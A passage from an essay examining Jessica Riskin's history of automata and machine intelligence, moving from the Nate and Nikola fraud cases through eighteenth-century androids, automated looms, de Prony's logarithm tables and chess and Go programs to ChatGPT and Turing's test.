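A recent American prosecution helps to separate them, though the comparison is not Riskin's. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud after he had raised more than $40 million. The app offered to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. In its announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that Saniger told investors AI did this without human intervention, apart from a few "edge cases". It alleged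 that the true automation rate was effectively zero, that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre filled in the checkout pages by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed the rate.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment markets, sued him at the same time. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) covers spring 2019 to December 2022. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the claims against him remain allegations. *The First Real Test* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says both cases were still in their early stages in June 2026. He was free on a $250,000 bond, and the criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026.

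If the allegations are true, Nate resembled the Turk in that customers dealt with what they took to be a machine while hidden people did the work. Quinn Emanuel also reports an allegation that staff prioritized investors' orders so that the service would look seamless, a little like Maelzel's careful routine with the doors. But neither Saniger nor his investors thought the task was beyond a machine. Prosecutors say he had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, and that the company eventually used simple bots for some orders. The alleged fraud hid the gap between what he had promised and what his engineers had achieved so far.

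The same law firm's note describes a case even further from artificial life. The SEC alleged that the founder of Nikola, a truck company, promoted a prototype with a video in which it seemed to drive along a road but was rolling downhill. Nikola settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Nobody doubted that a truck could drive down a road, so a fraud by itself is poor evidence of what its maker believed machines could never do. Riskin needs separate evidence about belief to use the Duck or the Turk in that way, and her best evidence for the Turk is Poe, who wrote more than sixty years after Kempelen built it.

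### The Lady-musician and a rival reading

Riskin's reading also assumes that people looked at these figures and wondered where machines stopped and human beings began. Adelheid Voskuhl disputes this for the two androids she has studied, the Lady-musician that the Jaquet-Droz family finished in 1774 and a smaller dulcimer player made by David Roentgen and Peter Kinzing in the German town of Neuwied. In *Androids in the Enlightenment*, she counts at least ten prominent automata of this sort, built between 1735 and 1810.

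The Lady-musician plays her instrument by pressing the keys with her own fingers. She also moves her head, eyes and torso, and her chest rises and falls. These movements aren't needed to produce the music, but they mattered in the culture of the time. In his 1753 keyboard manual, C. P. E. Bach taught that musicians could not move an audience without being moved themselves, and listeners judged this partly by a performer's face and posture. Voskuhl connects the androids to this sentimental culture. In her account, as summarized in Enfilade (2014), a newsletter on eighteenth-century art, the fear that people had become indistinguishable from machines came only later, with factory production.

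The Lady-musician's breathing supports Voskuhl's view. It only gives the impression of a young woman absorbed in her playing, whereas the Flute-player's breath produced the sound, and Vaucanson had to get its pressure right or the note would fail. In Riskin's terms, the Flute-player simulates breathing and the Lady-musician only represents it, even though her makers worked more than thirty years later and knew how to model a hand on its bones.

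The two historians disagree less than it seems, though. Voskuhl argues against finding industrial anxiety in the eighteenth century, while Riskin's claim is about curiosity over what machinery could do, which doesn't require factories or fear. *The Early Modern Machine* (Riskin, 2014) opens with a warning close to Voskuhl's, that students who grew up with Google too easily imagine all earlier machines as hissing industrial hulks or rigid clockwork. According to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, Voskuhl suggests only that scholars shouldn't *always* analyse the old androids together with modern humanoid machines.

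Voskuhl's argument can't rule out the human-machine boundary as a question of the period. In 1747, well before the factory age, La Mettrie was already using Vaucanson's figures to argue that human beings are machines. But he was a philosopher with a case to make, and the people who paid to see the Lady-musician may well have come for the music and the manners. Voskuhl's reading of that figure is more convincing than Riskin's, so Riskin's case for the 1770s rests mainly on the anatomy of the hands.

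## The automatic loom, the chess computer and ChatGPT

Riskin's second argument in "The Defecating Duck" is about intelligence rather than life. She holds that what machines can do and what people count as intelligence keep redefining each other. Once a machine takes over a task, people tend to stop seeing that task as a sign of intelligence, and builders then attempt the ability people prize instead. Her first example is the automatic loom, which Vaucanson built after the Duck and which did not resemble any living thing.

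### The loom

The French government appointed Vaucanson inspector of silk manufactures in 1741. In 1744 the silk workers of Lyon revolted against regulations he had helped to draft, which favoured the merchants over the master weavers, and he fled the city. A review of his automatic loom did not appear until 1745, and Riskin dates the loom to 1747, although popular accounts sometimes say the workers were rioting against it.

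Weaving a pattern requires lifting a different set of warp (lengthwise) threads before each pass of the shuttle. On older looms an assistant did this by pulling bundles of cords. Vaucanson's loom instead used a cylinder pierced with holes to match the pattern. At each step the cylinder pressed against a set of horizontal needles, each attached to a cord that ran down to the warp. If a needle met a hole, it stayed in place, and a rising bar caught its cord and lifted the threads. Solid metal pushed the other needles back, so the bar missed their cords and those threads stayed down. The mechanism did the assistant's job without copying the assistant's arms or judgement, and Riskin treats it as functional replacement.

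Someone also had to translate the artist's design, drawn on squared paper, into those bundles of cords, a job called reading the design. Riskin reports that it took three or four years to learn and was considered the most intelligent work in the trade. With the new loom, a reader supposedly needed only to count to ten, so manufacturers could hire lower-paid workers.

Silk reeling remained skilled work. A reeler unwinds several cocoons in hot water and joins their filaments into one thread, and she has to notice when a filament is thinning and add a fresh cocoon in time. The job the trade considered clever turned out to be easier to mechanize than reeling, which had been left to peasant women.

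The claim about counting to ten was meant to sell Vaucanson's loom, though, and few manufacturers ever used it. Joseph-Marie Jacquard made the idea practical in the early 1800s by replacing the cylinder with a chain of punched cards. Even then, much of the skill had moved to an earlier stage of the work, where an artist had to draw the pattern and somebody had to punch the holes correctly.

### Manufacturing logarithms

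Arithmetic changed in a similar way. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the new decimal system of measures. He had read Adam Smith on pin-making, where each worker performs one small step, and he divided the calculations the same way. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned these into starting numbers and instructions. Sixty to eighty clerks did the rest, which required only addition and subtraction.

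A table of squares shows how addition can be enough:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 2 |

A first difference is the gap between one square and the next, and a second difference is the gap between neighbouring first differences. For squares the second difference is always 2, because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which grows by 2 each time n grows by 1. A clerk can therefore find the square of 7 without multiplying or knowing what a square is. He adds 2 to the previous first difference, 11, to get 13, and then adds 13 to 36, the square of 6, to get 49.

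Any polynomial works this way, though a formula with a cube in it needs third differences, and so on. Logarithms aren't polynomials, but over a short stretch a polynomial can match them to the required number of decimals. De Prony's experts had to find suitable polynomials and decide how far the clerks could safely go before they needed new starting values.

Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine, begun in the 1820s, to do the clerks' part with toothed wheels. In his 1832 book on manufactures, he discussed de Prony's office as a case of "the division of mental labour". He reported that nine-tenths of the clerks knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and that these clerks usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more.

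For Riskin, this is part of how calculation stopped being seen as a mark of intelligence. But de Prony's clerks were doing the work some thirty years before Babbage began his engine. Calculation lost its standing when de Prony used people to show that it could be divided into steps that needed no understanding, so a machine may confirm such a change without having caused it.

That also complicates the line of descent that Riskin draws from looms to computers. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she said that Babbage modelled both his engines on automatic looms. Her claim is right for the later Analytical Engine, which was designed to take its instructions from punched cards. But the Difference Engine used no cards, and de Prony's office is a more likely model for it.

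### From chess to Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second, which no human player does, so it too was a functional replacement. Kasparov suspected during the match that a person had intervened, which would have made Deep Blue a second Turk, but IBM denied it.

Riskin observes that people soon decided chess was not such a good test of intelligence after all and proposed the board game Go instead. Go was harder for computers because a player usually has a couple of hundred legal moves to choose from, against a few dozen in chess, and because it is much harder to tell from the board who is winning. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go.

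Nineteen years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. A version published the following year learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Go then lost its special status, much as chess had. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) lists chess and Go programs together as systems for "calculating good next moves", alongside translation software and face matching. She argues that the term "artificial intelligence" began as marketing in the 1950s and still has no precise definition.

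In Riskin's view, every definition of intelligence is historically contingent, and people form it partly by looking at the machines around them. This suggests a reply to AI researchers, who often complain that sceptics move the goalposts by naming a task that requires intelligence and then, once a machine does it, saying that it never did. The researchers are assuming that the definition in use when the engineers started work was the true one.

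Riskin is right about the history, but she is too easy on the sceptics, because some reasons for dropping a test are better than others. Chess looked like a sign of intelligence because the people who played it well could generally reason about other things too. Deep Blue played at championship level and could do nothing else, which showed that a machine can play chess well without being able to reason about other things. That was a good reason to drop the test. Someone who drops a test merely because a machine has passed it, and would drop any other test for the same reason, has learned nothing from the result. We can tell the two kinds of sceptic apart by asking them beforehand which result would change their minds.

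Not everyone redefines intelligence to exclude machines. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, Crockett (2025) interviewed Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas about how language models keep surprising scientists and why the definition of intelligence should be more complex than people generally think.

### Turing's imaginary machine

Riskin gave her own verdict on ChatGPT in *A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head*, published in The New York Review of Books in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released the chatbot. *A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head* begins with the 1950 paper in which Alan Turing proposed his test. An examiner converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person, both claiming to be the human, and tries to tell which is which. Turing illustrated the test with short pieces of imaginary dialogue, and in April 2023 Riskin put the questions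 from them to ChatGPT.

Turing's imaginary machine, asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, replies that it never could write poetry, whereas ChatGPT produced a poem of twenty-eight lines, twice the length of a sonnet. Turing's machine takes thirty seconds over an addition and gives an answer that is off by a hundred, while ChatGPT answered correctly at once. In a simple chess ending, Turing's machine finds the checkmate. ChatGPT moved the rook to the wrong square, announced mate, and became less coherent when Riskin pointed out the error.

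The best of Turing's exchanges is about Shakespeare. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", the machine says nobody wants to be compared to that. ChatGPT said "Certainly!" to both suggestions and wrote a new poem each time. The first line of its spring version was a syllable short, which was the problem Turing's machine had pointed out.

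Riskin compares ChatGPT's answers to the false books in a stage set. She finds individual personhood, and even charm, in Turing's machine, though she recognizes that Turing wrote its lines himself. The machines' different tasks also weaken her contrast between them. Turing's machine was pretending to be a person, and a person may well refuse to write a sonnet. ChatGPT wasn't pretending to be one, and its makers had trained it to be helpful, so it wrote the poem. Its compliance is little evidence of whether it could have refused convincingly.

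Language models can now write a fourteen-line sonnet, explain why "a spring day" doesn't scan and find the mate. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's test in its three-way format, with five-minute conversations. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, examiners took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted 30 per cent by the end of the twentieth century.

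Riskin wrote that whether or not such systems pass the test, "they're not intelligent", because they come from an engineering programme founded on the denial of intelligence. She shows that this denial was widespread among the founders. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby called real intelligence a myth, like the "real" magic a child believes in after watching conjuring tricks. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT in the 1980s, including one that took empty soda cans from offices, said that intelligence was in the eye of the observer.

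The history is persuasive, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Engineers can hold a false theory and still build something that works, as Vaucanson may have done with the Flute-player. And if Ashby was wrong about intelligence in people, he may have been just as wrong about it in machines.

### Hidden and poorly understood mechanisms

Riskin also writes that systems like ChatGPT exploit their audience's ignorance to appear to be a person. The same charge would fit the Duck, but the main text of her essay never mentions the Duck. A reader made the connection three months later in *ChatGPT and the Defecating Duck* (2023), a blog post that jokingly calls the Duck "a generative pretrained transformer", which is what GPT stands for. Riskin comes close to the joke herself when she likens the new systems to Charybdis, the whirlpool in the *Odyssey* that swallows the world and belches it out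 again.

The comparison is a poor account of how the machines work. The Duck's droppings did not come from its meal, whereas ChatGPT processes a user's question to produce its answer.

The audience's ignorance is also different, because the makers of a language model share some of it. Vaucanson knew where the grain stopped and Kempelen knew who was inside the cabinet, and either could have told the public in a sentence. Engineers write a language model's training procedure, but the training sets billions of numerical values that nobody chose individually. A company can publish all of these values, as some do, and still be unable to explain fully why the model gave a particular answer.

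Turing had foreseen this. He allowed a machine to take his test even if its engineers couldn't fully describe how it worked. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he argued that a thing seems intelligent only as long as the observer doesn't know all its rules. His friend Max Newman compared thought to the mosaics of Ravenna, which up close are "just a lot of little colored stones". Turing believed that human behaviour also followed rules, so people would look just as mechanical to anyone who knew enough about them.

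"Exploits" is therefore a fair word for some of what AI companies do, since many keep their training data secret and they choose to let a chatbot write "I". But the word doesn't fit ignorance that the makers share. Riskin's claim that the system is hollow also requires some knowledge of its inner workings. Somebody watched the grain stop inside the Duck, but Riskin reasons about ChatGPT from its design. She argues that Turing's machine would search at random or by fixed rules, so it could only seem to reflect. That argument works only if rules and chance can't add up to reflection. Coloured stones add up to pictures in Newman's mosaics, and it is hard to say why rules and chance couldn't add up to reflection in a computer if they do in a brain.

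### Contingent definitions and personhood

In 2003 Riskin treated definitions of intelligence as products of their time. Twenty years later she wrote that intelligence is a feature of the world, and that a humanlike intelligence resides in personhood, "in an interlocutor within". The later position looks like one more such definition. A historian applying her 2003 argument would list it after Go, because it appeared just as machines became able to produce essays that her students could hand in.

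The two essays can be reconciled, however, because the first is about what people have *called* intelligence and the second is about intelligence itself. Definitions of disease have also changed a great deal, though people were ill throughout. Riskin could also say that the earlier definitions of intelligence kept shifting because they all rested on performance, which a machine may always match in some other way. The failure of one test after another would then be a reason to stop looking for a better one. This is close to what she wrote in 2023, that people recognize an intelligent being "definitely not by giving it a test" but through sympathetic identification, a latching of minds.

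Riskin's later remarks on knowledge also help explain how she can call a definition contingent and still defend it. She told Carroll that "interpretation goes all the way down", so nobody has a view from nowhere, but that a self-aware interpretation is still a search for truth.

So the essays don't contradict each other. The harder problem is that sympathetic identification is also a test that machines can pass. Many people have become attached to chatbots and feel that somebody is there. If their feeling counts as recognition, some machines have an interlocutor within. If they are mistaken, the feeling is unreliable, and Riskin needs another reason to trust her own sense that nobody is there. She did grant in 2023 that conversations like those Turing imagined might be a compelling indication of intelligence, but she expected that a machine capable of them would be fundamentally different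 from generative AI.

Riskin's work on Lamarck suggests another criterion. In La Vie Zine's *A Purposeful Account of Life* (2026), she explained his view that only living things can compose and create, beginning with their own bodies. She herself endorses the narrower claim that living beings act purposefully and so affect the course of evolution. A language model running in a data centre doesn't build or maintain its own body, and this is much easier to check than whether it has an inner self. But building and maintaining a body is a criterion for life, and someone would still have to show that intelligence requires it. In the 2023 essay, Riskin wrote that it is "just a dogmatic assertion" to insist that ChatGPT can't be intelligent because it is a computer system and not a living thing.
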